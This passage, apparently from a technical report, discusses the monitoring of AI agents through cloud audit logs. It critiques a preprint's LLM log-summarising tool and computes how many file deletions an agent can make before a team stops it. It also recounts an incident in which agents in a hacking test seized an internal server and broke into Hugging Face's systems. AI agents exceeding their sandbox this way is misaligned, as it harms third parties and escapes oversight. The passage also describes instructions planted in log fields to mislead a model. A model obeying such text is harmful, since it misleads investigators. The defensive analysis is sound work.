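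Late events would probably cause the same kind of split. The preprint does not describe rereading past periods, so a download event that reached the program after the session had closed would presumably start a new incident. The agent's tool for searching past activity would not help, because it uses `LookupEvents`, which searches an event history that omits S3 data events.

The results are also weak evidence for several other reasons. The authors scored the reports themselves. They had no baseline, so the tests do not show whether the language model did better than a simple program that fills in a template from the same events. The scenarios ran in a clean account with no other traffic, so there was little to confuse with the scripts' activity. The table of settings has placeholders instead of the names of both models, so nobody can repeat the test with the same models. The authors acknowledge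 all of these problems except the missing model names, and they also acknowledge that they released no code.

They also identify a risk in having a language model read audit logs. Callers choose the text of file names and user agents, and CloudTrail records it unchanged. That text could contain instructions that lead the model to write a misleading report. They recommend shortening these fields and clearly marking them as data, although their prototype does neither. An investigator who uses such a tool should check its conclusions against the logged events.

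### When the delay matters

Delivery delay matters most to someone who wants to stop an agent that is still working. The number of further actions it can take before anyone intervenes is its rate of work multiplied by the sum of the delivery delay and the time people need to react. For an agent that deletes 30 files a minute and a team that reacts within five minutes, the result depends heavily on the service:

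| Where the agent deletes files | Delivery delay | Deletions before the team stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Google Drive | 2 minutes | 210 |
| S3, through CloudTrail files | 5 minutes | 300 |
| SharePoint, through the unified audit log | 60 to 90 minutes | 1,950 to 2,850 |

Few agents run long enough to reach the last row, so in SharePoint the team would usually discover the deletions after the agent had finished. A limit in the program that runs the agent, such as a pause after 50 deletions, does not depend on the audit log. The log is then still useful as a second safeguard if that program fails.

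Stopping an agent on partial evidence is usually a small risk, because the team can start it again, but reversing its changes can do more harm. For example, the 20 new Drive files in the worked example could be copies of SharePoint files that the agent then deleted. At 14:30, an administrator would see 20 unexpected files in Drive and no SharePoint deletion records. If the administrator deleted the copies, believing the originals were safe, that could destroy the only easily reachable versions. Waiting until SharePoint's watermark passes 14:20 would avoid the mistake. If waiting is impossible, the administrator can check SharePoint itself for the originals, or move the copies somewhere safe instead of deleting them.

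Delivery delay matters little to an investigator who starts days later, because nearly all events have arrived by then. Missing records and expired retention periods are the bigger obstacles.

Faster log delivery also matters little when people receive a warning and decide not to act on it. In OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident, a monitoring tool alerted staff on 27 June 2026 to unusual network activity in the research environment. Responders traced it to agents in a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal software server. It took the server offline, and tests of this kind resumed two days later. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems by a different route. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and linked it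 to the break-in the next day. Faster logs would not have changed the decision in June, because the responders already knew which test the activity came from.
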